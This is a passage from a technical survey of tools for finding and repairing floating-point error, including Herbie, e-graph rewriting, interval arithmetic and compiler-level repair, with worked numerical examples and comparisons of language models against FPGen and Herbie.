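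Rathnasuriya and colleagues built a detector, GPU-NBDetect, which changes inputs in much the same way as NumFuzz and compares the GPU's results with a CPU's. It reported 226 bugs in 186 functions, and developers confirmed 60 of them. On CUDA Math it found 84 bugs and Xscope found 28, but 48 of the 84 were rounding, conversion or data type problems, which Xscope does not check for. In the categories that both tools cover, GPU-NBDetect found 36 bugs to Xscope's 28.

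Their definition of a bug is also broad. One of their examples is an overflow in the hyperbolic cosine of 36,864, where infinity is again the right answer. They count a rounding bug when the two processors' results differ by more than 10⁻⁷, whatever the size of the result. Above about 5 × 10⁸, neighbouring doubles are further apart than that, so a difference in the last binary digit counts as a bug. Nvidia's developers pointed out that the rounding differences were within the library's documented accuracy.

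## Herbie: rewriting expressions where sampling finds error

An error-triggering input shows a developer that a formula needs fixing, but the developer still has to find a more accurate one. Herbie automates this step. It searches for inputs where the formula is inaccurate and for alternative formulas that equal the original in real arithmetic but round differently. Researchers have since compared language models with Herbie on this task.

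### How the two searches work together

In the version that Panchekha and colleagues published in 2015, Herbie takes one expression and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 256 inputs as random bit patterns, so that very small and very large numbers are as likely as ordinary ones.
2. Calculate the exact answer for each input, raising the precision until the first 64 bits stop changing for all of them.
3. Find the four operations that lose the most accuracy. For each operation, calculate the operands exactly, round them to doubles, apply the operation and compare the result with the exact one. This "local error" leaves out any error that the operands picked up earlier.
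4. Rewrite these operations with rules from algebra, such as a − b = (a² − b²)/(a + b), and simplify the results.
5. Create further candidates by expanding the operations into series around zero or infinity and keeping the first three nonzero terms.
6. Measure all the candidates on the 256 inputs. Keep a small set that includes the best formula for every input.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 three times, starting from a different formula each time. Then join the remaining formulas with if-statements, so that each one handles the inputs it suits.

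Many rewrites help only in combination. The expression (1/(x − 1) − 2/x) + 1/(x + 1) loses accuracy in the final addition because the terms nearly cancel. Putting the first two fractions over a common denominator helps little on its own. Herbie also has to combine the result with the third fraction and simplify the numerator to 2, which gives 2/(x³ − x). It therefore treats a chain of up to eight rewrites as a single step.

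### √(x + 1) − √x with actual numbers

The standard textbook example is √(x + 1) − √x for large x. Multiplying and dividing by the sum of the two roots gives 1/(√(x + 1) + √x), which has no subtraction. The table compares the two formulas at x = 10¹⁴ in double precision.

| Step | Computed value | Exact value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 100000000000001 | 100000000000001 | 0 |
| √(x + 1) | 10000000.0000000503 | 10000000.0000000500 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
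| √x | 10000000 | 10000000 | 0 |
| √(x + 1) − √x | 5.0291419 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.9999999999999875 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.8 × 10⁻³ |
| √(x + 1) + √x | 20000000.0000000522 | 20000000.0000000500 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1/(√(x + 1) + √x) | 4.9999999999999872 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.9999999999999875 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Doubles near 10⁷ are 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ apart. The exact square root of x + 1 lies 26.84 of these steps above 10⁷, and the processor rounds it to 27. Subtracting 10⁷ leaves 27 steps instead of 26.84, a relative error of 0.58%. The rewritten formula uses the same rounded root but adds 10⁷ to it, which keeps the relative error small. The final result is the double nearest to the exact answer.

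Herbie's local error is about 45 bits for the subtraction and zero for the two square roots, so Herbie correctly starts its search at the subtraction. The function's own condition number is always below ½, so the error comes from the formula used to compute it.

At x = 10¹⁶, x + 1 rounds to x and the original formula returns 0 instead of 5 × 10⁻⁹, an error of about 62 bits. It also returns 0 for every x above 1.8 × 10¹⁶, a range that contains nearly half of all positive doubles. The rewritten formula is accurate for these inputs too.

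### Series and input ranges

Algebraic rules are not always enough to remove the error, so Herbie also uses series expansions. The JavaScript library Math.js computed the imaginary part of a complex cosine as ½ sin x · (e⁻ʸ − eʸ). For y = 10⁻¹⁷, both exponentials round to 1 and the result is 0. Herbie replaced the formula for small y with the series −sin x · (y + y³/6 + y⁵/120), which gives the right answer there. But at y = 10, the polynomial in brackets gives 1,010 instead of 11,013, so the original formula is still needed for large y. Near y = 0.016, both formulas have relative errors of a few parts in 10¹⁵, so that is a good place to switch.

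Herbie uses its samples to find the boundaries between ranges that use different formulas. It sorts the sampled inputs by one variable and works out the best way to split them into two ranges, then three, and so on, building each time on the best splits found so far. An extra range must reduce the error by more than one bit. Without this requirement, Herbie could use a different formula for every sampled input and do badly on all the others. Once it has chosen the ranges, Herbie locates each boundary more exactly with a binary search between the two neighbouring samples.

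### The original evaluation

Panchekha and colleagues tested Herbie on 28 problems from Richard Hamming's textbook *Numerical Methods for Scientists and Engineers*. They measured the average error on 100,000 new random inputs per problem. Herbie improved all 28 expressions by at least one bit, and some by up to 60 bits. Hamming gives solutions for 11 of the problems. Herbie's formula was more accurate than Hamming's on three, less accurate on two and equally accurate on six. Splitting the input range contributed to the improvement in 17 problems. The typical rewritten program was 40% slower than the original.

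They also collected 118 formulas from physics papers, definitions of mathematical functions and similar sources. Of these, 75 were significantly inaccurate on random inputs, and Herbie improved 54 of them. The developers of Math.js accepted two patches based on Herbie's output. A colleague's clustering algorithm produced negative probabilities because of a formula with 17 bits of average error. The colleague had reduced the error to ten bits by hand, and Herbie reduced it to four.

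### E-graphs and equality saturation

The number of equivalent formulas grows so quickly that a program can't list them one by one. An e-graph, short for equivalence graph, stores them compactly by grouping equal expressions into classes. The operands of each stored operation are classes, not individual expressions. For example, a product of ten factors that can each be written in two ways has 1,024 versions, but the e-graph needs only ten classes with two members each, plus the multiplications that connect them.

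Equality saturation fills an e-graph by applying rules. Wherever the left side of a rule matches, the procedure adds the right side to the same equivalence class and keeps the left side. It continues until no rule adds anything new or, more often, until the graph reaches a size limit. It then extracts formulas from the graph, usually those that take the least computation.

The order of the rules matters much less than in ordinary rewriting because the old form stays in the graph. *Target-Aware Implementation of Real Expressions* (Saiki, Ponce and colleagues, 2024) lists the main rules that turn √(x + 1) − √x into the better formula. In the table, D stands for √(x + 1) + √x.

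| Formula | Rule that produces it | Double-precision result at x = 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| √(x + 1) − √x | original | 0 |
| ((√(x + 1))² − (√x)²)/D | a − b = (a² − b²)/(a + b) | 0 |
| ((x + 1) − x)/D | (√a)² = a | 0 |
| (1 + (x − x))/D | a + b = b + a, then (a + b) − c = a + (b − c) | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/D | a − a = 0, then a + 0 = a | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The first two rewrites don't improve the result at this input, so a search that required improvement at every step would stop too early.

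The 2015 version of Herbie used e-graphs only to simplify formulas after a rewrite, and only for a limited number of rounds. *egg*, a fast library for equality saturation, made wider use of e-graphs practical. According to the 2020 *egg* paper, the library simplifies expressions over 3,000 times faster than Herbie's first simplifier, and Herbie has used it by default since version 1.4.

An e-graph contains no information about accuracy. Two formulas in the same equivalence class can differ by 60 bits of error. Saiki and colleagues point out that extraction requires evaluating accuracy one operation at a time, which is hard. Herbie therefore still extracts many candidates and tests them on sampled inputs.

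UW PLSE's *Herbie, the Numerical Compiler* (2024) reports that Herbie now returns several programs, from fast but less accurate to slow but more accurate, and the user chooses among them. According to Herbie's release notes, version 2.3 searches from all candidates in parallel instead of picking one at a time. Together with other changes, this gave results about 9% better than version 2.2 on 563 benchmarks.

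### More reliable reference values

Both searches depend on the exact answers from step 2, so a faulty reference value could misdirect Herbie just as it misdirected LSGA. The original rule stopped adding precision once the answers stopped changing, but an answer can stop changing while it is still wrong. For √(x + 1) − √x at x = 10¹⁰⁰, calculations with 80 and 160 bits both incorrectly give 0. Herbie was partly protected because all 256 inputs had to be stable at once. When Panchekha and colleagues repeated their calculations with 65,536 bits, every reference value stayed the same after rounding to double precision.

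Herbie's current arithmetic library, Rival, uses interval arithmetic instead. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the exact answer and raises the precision until both round to the same double. At x = 10¹⁰⁰ and 80 bits, the interval is very wide, which shows that the precision is too low.

Some intervals never become narrow. An intermediate value such as e raised to the power e¹⁰⁰ is too large for the underlying high-precision library, however many digits it uses, because the library limits the size of the exponent. Flatt and Panchekha's *Making Interval Arithmetic Robust to Overflow* solves most of these cases with "movability flags", which record whether more precision could still narrow an interval. If it could not, Rival gives up on the input instead of trying forever.

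Rival also handles preconditions, which restrict the inputs. They can be explicit, such as a range set by the user, or implicit, such as the need for a nonnegative number under a square root. *An Interval Arithmetic for Robust Error Estimation* (2021) explains how the library tests a whole region at once and discards it if it contains no valid input. Herbie can then sample from the valid regions, even if they are so small that random bit patterns would almost never fall in them.

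### What an average can hide

Herbie compares formulas by their average error over the sampled inputs. Panchekha and colleagues found that almost every input had either less than 8 bits of error or more than 48, so the average roughly measures how many inputs a formula fails on. Herbie mostly improves formulas by reducing that number, but a user who cares about the worst case needs to know whether it reaches zero.

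Herbie's rewrites reduced the average error in all 28 textbook problems, but often barely reduced the largest error found. Panchekha and colleagues sampled each problem for ten hours, testing between 3.7 million and 96 million inputs. The largest error they found fell by more than one bit in seven problems, by more than a tenth of a bit in two others, and by at most a tenth of a bit in the remaining 19.

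The Herbie evaluation also tested every single-precision input for four problems. Rewriting √(x + 1) − √x reduced the maximum error from 29.8 bits to 2 bits. For 1/√x − 1/√(x + 1), the maximum fell only from 29.5 to 29.0 bits.

Herbie can easily leave a small region of high error unfixed. Suppose a formula has an error of 60 bits on 0.1% of all bit patterns. The probability that all 256 samples miss this region is 77%. Even if the samples represent it perfectly, it adds only 0.06 bits to the average error, so removing it would not justify an extra branch, which carries a one-bit penalty. More samples make a miss less likely, but they don't increase the region's weight in the average. The ranges found by EIFFEL reduced Herbie's maximum error because they direct samples to such regions.

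The main example in the 2015 paper, the quadratic formula (−b − √(b² − 4ac))/2a, has bad regions of this kind. Herbie's output splits the inputs by b:

| Range of b | Formula |
|---|---|
| below 0 | (4ac/(−b + √(b² − 4ac)))/2a |
| 0 to 10¹²⁷ | (−b − √(b² − 4ac))/2a |
| above 10¹²⁷ | −b/a + c/b |

The first formula avoids cancellation, and the third is a series that avoids the overflow of b². In double precision, b² overflows only when b is above 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴, not above about 10¹²⁷ as Panchekha and colleagues say. Between these two values, the original formula can still be more accurate. With a = 10¹²⁶, c = 10¹²⁷ and b just above 10¹²⁷, the exact answer is −8.873. The original formula gets this right, but the series gives −9, an error of 1.4%. When b is just below 10¹²⁷, the rewritten program returns −8.873, so its result jumps as b crosses that value. The series is accurate only if 4ac is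 much smaller than b², and a branch that depends on b alone can't check this. Random bit patterns seldom give a, b and c the magnitudes that reveal the problem.

The first formula has a larger gap. With a = 1, b = −10²⁰⁰ and c = 10²⁰⁰, the exact answer is very close to 1, but b² overflows, so the original returns minus infinity and the rewritten program returns 0. This overflow affects about a quarter of all negative doubles. The samples could not have missed a region that large, but the search had not produced a branch for it. A later version of Herbie does better. For a close variant of the formula, Saiki and colleagues show output that also has a boundary near −10¹³².

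Unlike sampling, static analysis covers every input in a range. *Combining Tools for Optimization and Analysis of Floating-Point Computations* (2018) used Daisy, the tool that checked the N-body kernels, to compute upper bounds on the rounding error before and after Herbie's rewriting. The last column shows the bounds after Daisy also applied its own rewriting to Herbie's output.

| Expression | Original | After Herbie | After Herbie and Daisy |
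|---|---|---|---|
| √(x + 1) − √x | 0.041 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| (1 − cos x)/sin x | 22,200 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁶ | 9.7 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| DQMOM | 2 | 42,100 | 0.67 |
| 1/√x − 1/√(x + 1) | 4.1 × 10⁻¹² | possible division by zero | possible division by zero |

Two of the limits fell enormously, which is strong evidence that these repairs work throughout the range. DQMOM's limit rose by a factor of about 20,000, though Daisy's analysis may be coarser for the new formula. The last row is the function whose maximum error hardly improved in the exhaustive test, but Daisy's warning doesn't prove that the rewritten formula ever divides by zero.

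### Rules that fail at a few points

The rule a + b = (a² − b²)/(a − b) helps remove cancellation, but it divides by zero when a = b. Panchekha and colleagues avoided rules that are false for real numbers, but argued that a wrong rule would do no harm because Herbie would discard the inaccurate results. They tested this with wrong rules made by pairing the left side of each rule with the right sides of others. Herbie took twice as long, but its output stayed the same.

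Those rules were wrong almost everywhere, so any sample would expose them. A rule that fails only at isolated points is much harder to catch. Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026), in *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, report that Herbie uses the rule above to rewrite sin(x + ε) − sin x as

cos x · sin ε + (sin² ε · sin x)/(−1 − cos ε)

This rewrite is accurate for small ε, where the original formula loses accuracy to cancellation. But when x = 1 and ε is the double closest to π, cos ε rounds to −1, so the denominator becomes 0 and the rewritten formula returns infinity. The original formula returns the correct answer, about −1.68. Few random samples are close enough to an odd multiple of π to reveal this error.

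A false equality can also spread inside an e-graph. If the graph contains 0/0, the rule a/a = 1 makes 0/0 equal to 1. Since 0 = 2 · 0, 0/0 is also equal to 2 · (0/0), which is 2. The classes for 1 and 2 then merge, and soon all numbers are equal. Herbie checks for such merges and recovers from them.

A sounder approach is to apply a rule only where it is valid. *Better Together* (2023) does this with egglog, a successor to egg that can store facts about each class. It tracks the range of values that an expression can take and which expressions can never be equal. One of its examples is ∛(v + 1) − ∛v, which needs the difference-of-cubes formula

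x − y = (x³ − y³)/(x² + xy + y²)

The denominator is zero only if x and y are both zero, which is impossible here because v + 1 never equals v. So egglog can apply the rule safely, which reduces the error from extremely high to nearly zero. According to Herbie's release notes, the egglog version now gives better results than the default one but is still much slower.

Pal and colleagues examined whether a program could also write the rules. Their system, Enumo, lets the user guide a search for new rules and can derive rules for functions such as sine from a few trusted definitions. To compare Enumo's rules with Herbie's 358 hand-written ones and those of Ruler, an earlier tool, they ran Herbie with each rule set on 170 benchmarks. They used 30 random seeds and no series expansion so that differences would come from the rules.

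The hand-written rules gave the most accurate programs, followed by Enumo's and then Ruler's. In the earlier paper on Ruler, *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (2021), inferred rules performed about as well as Herbie's own, but that test replaced only the rules for rational arithmetic.

Pal and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to Herbie's unsound rules, such as the one in the sine example. Enumo produces a version of that rule with the condition a − b ≠ 0, but Herbie was not designed to use conditional rules. The hand-written set has better average accuracy partly because it allows rewrites that fail at certain points, and those failures barely affect the average.

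They also asked language models for rules. The best set was better than Enumo's at deriving Herbie's rules for exponentials and logarithms, but worse for trigonometry. They kept only rules that they could derive from trusted ones. In a separate test on integer and logical rules, 36 of the models' 977 suggestions were false.

### Rewriting for a particular machine

The best formula also depends on which operations are available. Some processors have a fast but less accurate instruction for 1/x, and the programming language Julia has sine and cosine functions that take degrees. Herbie ignores most of these differences and uses a simple estimate of speed. Saiki and colleagues built a related tool, Chassis, that takes a description of the target processor or language. The description lists each operation's speed, its accuracy and the real-number formula it approximates. Chassis's e-graph contains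 both real-number formulas and the machine operations that implement them.

The expression ½ log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) is inaccurate near zero. Herbie rewrites it as ½(log1p(x) − log1p(−x)), where the library function log1p(x) computes log(1 + x) accurately. Sun's mathematical library fdlibm has an internal routine for log((1 + x)/(1 − x)). If the description given to Chassis includes this routine, Chassis calls it once instead of calling log1p twice.

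Saiki and colleagues tested 547 expressions on nine targets. At the same accuracy, Chassis's programs were up to twice as fast as Herbie's. But for 19 expressions, Chassis found nothing similar to Herbie's most accurate programs, possibly because its larger e-graphs reached their size limit sooner.

*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) presents GrowLibm, a tool for finding which new library functions would help Herbie most. GrowLibm collects the intermediate formulas that Herbie tries while working on many expressions from one application. It looks for short pieces that recur and that Herbie can't improve on its own, and estimates how much an accurate version of each would help. An expert then writes the new library function.

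One source of expressions was PROJ, a library for map projections. Its code for the official Swiss projection contains three formulas that are inaccurate on some inputs, including log(tan(π/4 + x/2)). Herbie can repair only one of them. Two new functions suggested by GrowLibm raised Herbie's accuracy score for one PROJ calculation from 56.0% to 93.5%. Across the three applications in the study, calculations became up to 2.2 times faster at the same accuracy.

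The expert's version of log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) is a polynomial that is accurate only for |x| below 0.1716. In PROJ, x is the eccentricity of the Earth times a sine, so it stays below 0.082. At x = 0.9, the polynomial would be wrong by 2.5%. PROJ can use this faster method because the range of x is known, but the function is unsafe to copy into a program with larger inputs.

### From one expression to a whole program

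In a program, the inaccurate expression usually receives values that other code has already rounded. Suppose one function calculates a = x + 1 and passes it to another, which calculates √a − √x. Herbie could rewrite the second function as (a − x)/(√a + √x). At x = 10¹⁶, however, a has been rounded to x, so both versions return 0. Fixing this requires combining the two pieces of code so that the calculation doesn't depend on recovering the lost 1 from a.

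It may also be hard to tell which expressions need repair. Panchekha and colleagues did not establish whether the 75 inaccurate formulas in their collection were inaccurate on realistic inputs. *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging* (Kulkarni and Panchekha, 2025) presents ExplaniFloat, a debugging tool that runs the program and points to suspicious operations. It combines condition numbers with a separate check for overflow. On 546 benchmark expressions, it detected 96.1% of the errors, and 80.0% of its warnings were correct. But like the searches for error-triggering inputs, it can only report errors on the inputs it is given.

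Herbie also doesn't consider how often a program repeats a formula when rewriting it, and Panchekha and colleagues left error accumulation in loops to future work. In *Intra-Procedural Optimization of the Numerical Accuracy of Programs*, Damouche, Martel and Chapoutot (2015) transform larger pieces of code instead of single expressions.

Panchekha and colleagues left GCC's -ffast-math option off in their tests because it often removed Herbie's improvements. The option allows the compiler to rearrange floating-point operations as if they were exact.

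Poseidon therefore works inside the compiler. *Thinking Fast and Correct* (Qian, Sathia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it compiles a program twice. The first version records the values that reach each calculation during a small sample run. During the second compilation, Poseidon generates alternative formulas, estimates their speed and accuracy on the recorded values, and chooses a combination for the whole program. *Poseidon* (2026), a later paper by the same group, lists Herbie's rewrites as one source of these alternatives. Another is lower precision for calculations that can tolerate it.

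On LULESH, a test program that simulates fluid motion, Poseidon's version gave exactly the same result as a 512-bit simulation, with little loss of speed. On a program that differentiates quaternions, which represent rotations, Poseidon's version was 1.46 times faster with a relative error of 10⁻⁷.

The recorded values address one of Herbie's weaknesses, because the compiler measures each formula's error on numbers that the program uses, not on random bit patterns. But the recorded values come from one small run, so a later run may apply a rewritten formula to values for which nobody has measured its error.

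## Language models as error finders and as rewriters

FPGen uses a solver to find error-triggering inputs, and Herbie uses a fixed set of rules to rewrite formulas. Large language models might be able to do both, since their training data includes many textbook examples of cancellation and ways to avoid it. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar compared six models with FPGen at finding inputs and with Herbie at rewriting formulas. Four of the models (Phi4, Gemma3, GPT-OSS and Qwen3) ran locally, and the other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the six was among the most capable models of its time, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

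### Searching for inputs

The search keeps most of FPGen's procedure but replaces symbolic execution with a language model:

1. Find a starting input in a short warm-up phase.
2. Divide the input values at random into two groups, and fix one group at the best values found so far.
3. Send the model the program's source code, the fixed values, the best input so far and its relative error. Ask for new values for the other group.
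4. Run the program on these values in double precision and in 256-bit arithmetic, and keep the input if its error is the largest yet.
5. After ten tries without improvement, fix some of the remaining values too. When there are none left to fix, start again with the full set.

Nguyen and colleagues used the 21 programs on which Guo and Rubio-González had tested FPGen. They translated the programs from C to Python in case the models had seen the benchmark and its worst known inputs in training. Each model had an hour per program, enough for about 2,600 prompts on average. The table compares the largest relative error that FPGen found with the largest that any model found.

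| Program | Best model result | FPGen |
|---|---|---|
| Compensated sum | 1.0 (GPT-OSS) | 1.0 |
| Recursive sum | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ (GPT-OSS) | 1.0 |
| Dot product | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ (GPT-OSS) | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Weighted mean | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ (all six) | 1.0 |
| LU factorization | 0.25 (Claude Haiku) | 2.7 |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.9 (Claude Haiku) | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QR factorization | 6.0 × 10²² (GPT-OSS) | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
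| Weighted kurtosis | 0.67 (Phi4) | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| Weighted variance (wvariance-w) | 2.1 (Phi4) | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Weighted absolute deviation | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ (Phi4) | 1.0 |

By the researchers' count, the models did better on nine programs, FPGen did better on nine, and the results were about the same on three. But this count compares the best of six one-hour runs with a single two-hour run of FPGen. Phi4, the most successful model, found errors above 0.1% in seven programs, compared with FPGen's nine. The two approaches complement each other, since the six models together found errors above 0.1% in ten programs, including five where FPGen had missed them. Three of the five are wvariance-w, its square root and the kurtosis, where FPGen's symbolic execution had not reached an error path.

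In seven programs, all six models finished with the same error to five digits. The experiments used a fixed random seed, so this is almost certainly the error of the starting input, which no model improved on. On the weighted absolute deviation, four models finished at 4.1688, already above FPGen's 1.0, so some of the results credited to the models probably came from the warm-up.

The models did worst on simple sums and products. To make a sum lose 40 binary digits through cancellation, the new values have to match the fixed ones to about 12 decimal digits. A solver can calculate such values, but a language model has to write the digits correctly without using code to calculate them. This is probably why FPGen did much better on the recursive sum and the dot product.

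Nguyen and colleagues argue that the final error can understate the problem. On the recursive sum, Phi4's best input had a final error of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³, but an intermediate result had a relative error of up to 1.0. But ATOMU's false alarms show that a large intermediate error can be harmless if later operations make it negligible.

### What a relative error of 10¹⁸ means

Phi4's relative error of 1.15 × 10¹⁸ on the weighted absolute deviation is so large because relative error is divided by the exact answer, which was close to zero. The routine computes the data's average distance from their mean, which is near zero when, for example, the data are almost identical. If the program's result was off by 10⁻¹⁴, an ordinary rounding error for numbers near 100, the exact answer was about 10⁻³². With S3FP's minimum denominator of 0.001, the same discrepancy would count as an error of 10⁻¹¹.

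In such a case, the program's answer has no correct digits, which matters if a caller divides by it or takes its logarithm. For most other uses, 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻³² are both effectively zero. The enormous figure by itself mainly reflects a weakness of the measure, though the fault could be more serious, since Nguyen and colleagues do not give the absolute error.

The same applies to the QR factorization. For a 4 × 4 matrix with entries between −100 and 100, the numbers in the factors can't be much larger than 200, so a relative error of 6 × 10²² is possible only if the exact value is smaller than about 10⁻²⁰. Many of FPGen's errors also depend on a result near zero. In its four-number example, the relative error is 12 but the absolute error is only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ranking the tools by the size of relative errors above 1 therefore makes little sense.

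### Rewriting 2,470 expressions

For the second task, Nguyen and colleagues built new expressions by inserting some of Herbie's benchmark expressions into others, so that the models could not simply recall known answers. For example, substituting x² for a and x + 1 for b in a + b − 2 gives x² + x − 1. The resulting 2,470 expressions average 106 operations each.

Each model rewrote every expression once without feedback. It then had up to five more rounds in which the prompt listed its earlier attempts and their scores. Herbie ran five times with different random seeds. The score is the average number of bits of error over 256 sampled inputs, converted to a percentage so that 0 bits is 100% and 53 bits is 0%.

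Herbie improved 82.6% of the expressions, and the best model improved 80.4%. Feedback raised Phi4's share of improved expressions from 54.3% to 69.5% and Claude Haiku's from 66.7% to 72.5%.

The paper emphasizes the 431 expressions on which Herbie failed, and at least one model improved 422 of them. At least one model also scored higher than Herbie on 1,615 of all 2,470 expressions. But six models with up to six attempts each had up to 36 chances per expression, while Herbie had five. The more serious problem is that many of the models' rewrites compute a different function.

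### High scores for wrong formulas

The paper's example of a successful rewrite starts from this expression, where fmod(a, b) is the remainder of a divided by b:

x(x − 1)e²ʸ / fmod(eʸ, √cos y)²

Herbie lowered the formula's score from 75.8% to 50.5%. It replaced eʸ with 1 + y and √cos y with 1 − y²/4, which are good approximations only near y = 0. Qwen3 replaced the whole denominator with cos y and scored 100%, but the new formula gives different answers because the square of the remainder is not cos y.

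GPT-OSS did something similar with a two-branch expression. With s = x²(3 − 2x), the expression is s · log s / log(y + 1) if log(y + 1) is below about 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰³, and s · (log s − log(log(y + 1))) otherwise. GPT-OSS used the first formula for all inputs and replaced log(y + 1) with the more accurate log1p(y). The table gives both expressions' values at an ordinary input, calculated from the published formulas.

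| Rewrite | Input | Original value | Rewritten value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | x = 2, y = 1 | 56.1 | 27.4 | 75.8% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS | x = 0.5, y = 1 | −0.163 | −0.5 | 25.9% | 99.9% |

A formula that is wrong by a factor of two or three can score this well only if the test compares it with its own high-precision value instead of the original formula's. That test would also give 100% to a formula that returned 1 for every input. Herbie compares its candidates with the exact value of the original expression, so it would count a wrong formula as inaccurate. The feedback rounds, which produced GPT-OSS's rewrite, probably add to the problem because they show the model which of its earlier rewrites scored best, whether or not they were correct.

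Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-OSS's version no longer preserves the original meaning, and they report how often the models simplified expressions in this way. Claude Haiku removed the branches from 31.9% of the conditional expressions without feedback and from 27.7% with it. Among the 522 expressions containing constants with more than 15 digits, the models removed the constants in 33% to 77% of cases, and Herbie did so in 1.1%. Such a change is not always wrong, since two branches may compute the same function in different ways, so these figures don't measure how many rewrites changed the meaning. They do suggest that many did, so the 422 expressions that a model improved and Herbie did not can't all be counted as correct repairs.

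The reference values may also have put Herbie at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues computed them at a fixed precision of 256 bits, about 77 decimal digits. That is too few for √(x + 1) − √x at x = 10¹⁰⁰, so the original formula appears to have no error there and a correct repair is not counted as an improvement.

The paper's example of a failure by the models is an expression with three branches, one of which computes x¹⁰ + y³/(2x¹⁰). Herbie rewrote this branch to multiply ½y²x⁻¹⁰ by y and add x¹⁰ with a single rounding, and accuracy improved by 21%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the single rounding, but avoiding overflow is probably more important. At x = 10²⁰ and y = 10¹¹⁰, y³ overflows and the original returns infinity. Herbie's version has a largest intermediate value of about 10²²⁰ and returns the correct answer, 10²⁰⁰. The models mostly kept the original structure,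 which overflows.

### Comparisons that penalize wrong algebra

Panchekha, one of Herbie's developers, tested several OpenAI models on 11 expressions and scored the results with Herbie's accuracy measure. The table shows six of the 11, from Panchekha's *Does O3 beat a specalized numeric compiler?*, written the day o3-mini came out in early 2025.

| Expression | Original | Herbie | GPT-3.5 | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini-high |
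|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expq2 | 36% | 99% | 36% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| acos1m | 7% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| csqrt | 41% | 89% | 7% | 19% | 35% | 55% |
| jcobi | 49% | 96% | 18% | 8% | 34% | 48% |
| mixing | 44% | 96% | 3% | 3% | 75% | 28% |
| maksimov2 | 76% | 96% | 75% | 77% | 66% | 77% |

A mistake in algebra lowers the score here. Panchekha's *OpenAI o1 vs. Herbie* reports that o1-preview replaced b² − a² with (b − a)²/2 in jcobi. With a = 1 and b = 3, the replacement gives 2 instead of 8. Accuracy fell from 49% to 8%. Panchekha found that such mistakes were rare with o1 and had practically disappeared with o3-mini-high.

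Some of the models' repairs were better than Herbie's. The expression expq2, eˣ/(eˣ − 1), loses accuracy to cancellation near x = 0. Herbie replaced the denominator with expm1(x), a library function that computes eˣ − 1 accurately. o3-mini-high produced −1/expm1(−x), which needs one function call instead of two. Panchekha was unsure why this version was also more accurate but suspected overflow. Above x = 709.8, the numerator and denominator of Herbie's fraction both overflow and the result is NaN, while the model's version correctly returns 1.

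On acos1m, every model knew a trigonometric identity that Herbie lacked. If the expression is arccos(1 − x), as its name suggests, a suitable identity is

arccos(1 − x) = 2 arcsin √(x/2)

which follows from 1 − cos u = 2 sin²(u/2). At x = 10⁻²⁰, 1 − x rounds to 1 and the original returns 0. The right side gives the correct value, 1.41 × 10⁻¹⁰. Herbie does have many trigonometric rules, and Pal and colleagues found that its accuracy fell when they gave it only rules for rational arithmetic. But it cannot use an identity that is neither in its rule set nor derivable from it.

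Herbie clearly beat o3-mini-high on five of the 11 expressions, was well behind on one and was within a percentage point on the other five. The model had the most trouble with jcobi, mixing and maksimov2, which come from real code or research papers and are unlikely to be in textbooks. It also took up to 75 seconds per expression, while Herbie took at most four. Panchekha suggested that feedback from test runs would help the models. Later results from Nguyen and colleagues only partly support this, because their feedback also rewarded wrong formulas.

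### Recognizing errors in source code

A language model can also read a program and predict what will go wrong on a given input. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 90 short C programs and 1,130 inputs. For each input, the model had to list any cancellation, overflow, underflow, division by zero, NaN or test for equality between floating-point numbers. For example, one program takes the logarithm of cos x − y. With x = 0 and y = −0.5 there is no error, but with x = 0 and y = 1.5 the logarithm receives −0.5 and returns NaN.

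The 17 models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in October 2023, to Qwen 3.5 27B, released in February 2026. The others were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Phi-4 Reasoning, Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1T and R1T2, two sizes each of DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss, and three sizes of Gemma 3. Taldir and colleagues scored them by F1, which is

2 × correct labels / (2 × correct labels + false labels + missed labels)

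The largest gpt-oss model and Qwen 3.5 scored above 0.9 out of 1. The average score across all 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero, but only 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation, both of which depend on the relative sizes of intermediate values. The models also tended to miss overflows in the middle of a calculation when the final result was within range.

The wording of the prompt affected scores considerably. Qwen 3 scored 0.67 when the prompt only named the error types. Adding definitions raised its score to 0.86, and also asking it to explain each answer raised it to 0.89. With the same changes, Gemma 3 27B, which does not reason step by step before answering, went from 0.35 to 0.44 and then to 0.63.

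The reference labels came from FPChecker, a tool that monitors a program as it runs. The largest gpt-oss model's answers differed from FPChecker's on 86 inputs, and the model was right on 28 of them. FPChecker had missed errors such as invalid calls to library functions and cancellation inside fused multiply-adds. Taldir and colleagues changed the test programs so that FPChecker would detect these errors. They examined only one model's disagreements, so the labels may contain other mistakes that only another model would have exposed.

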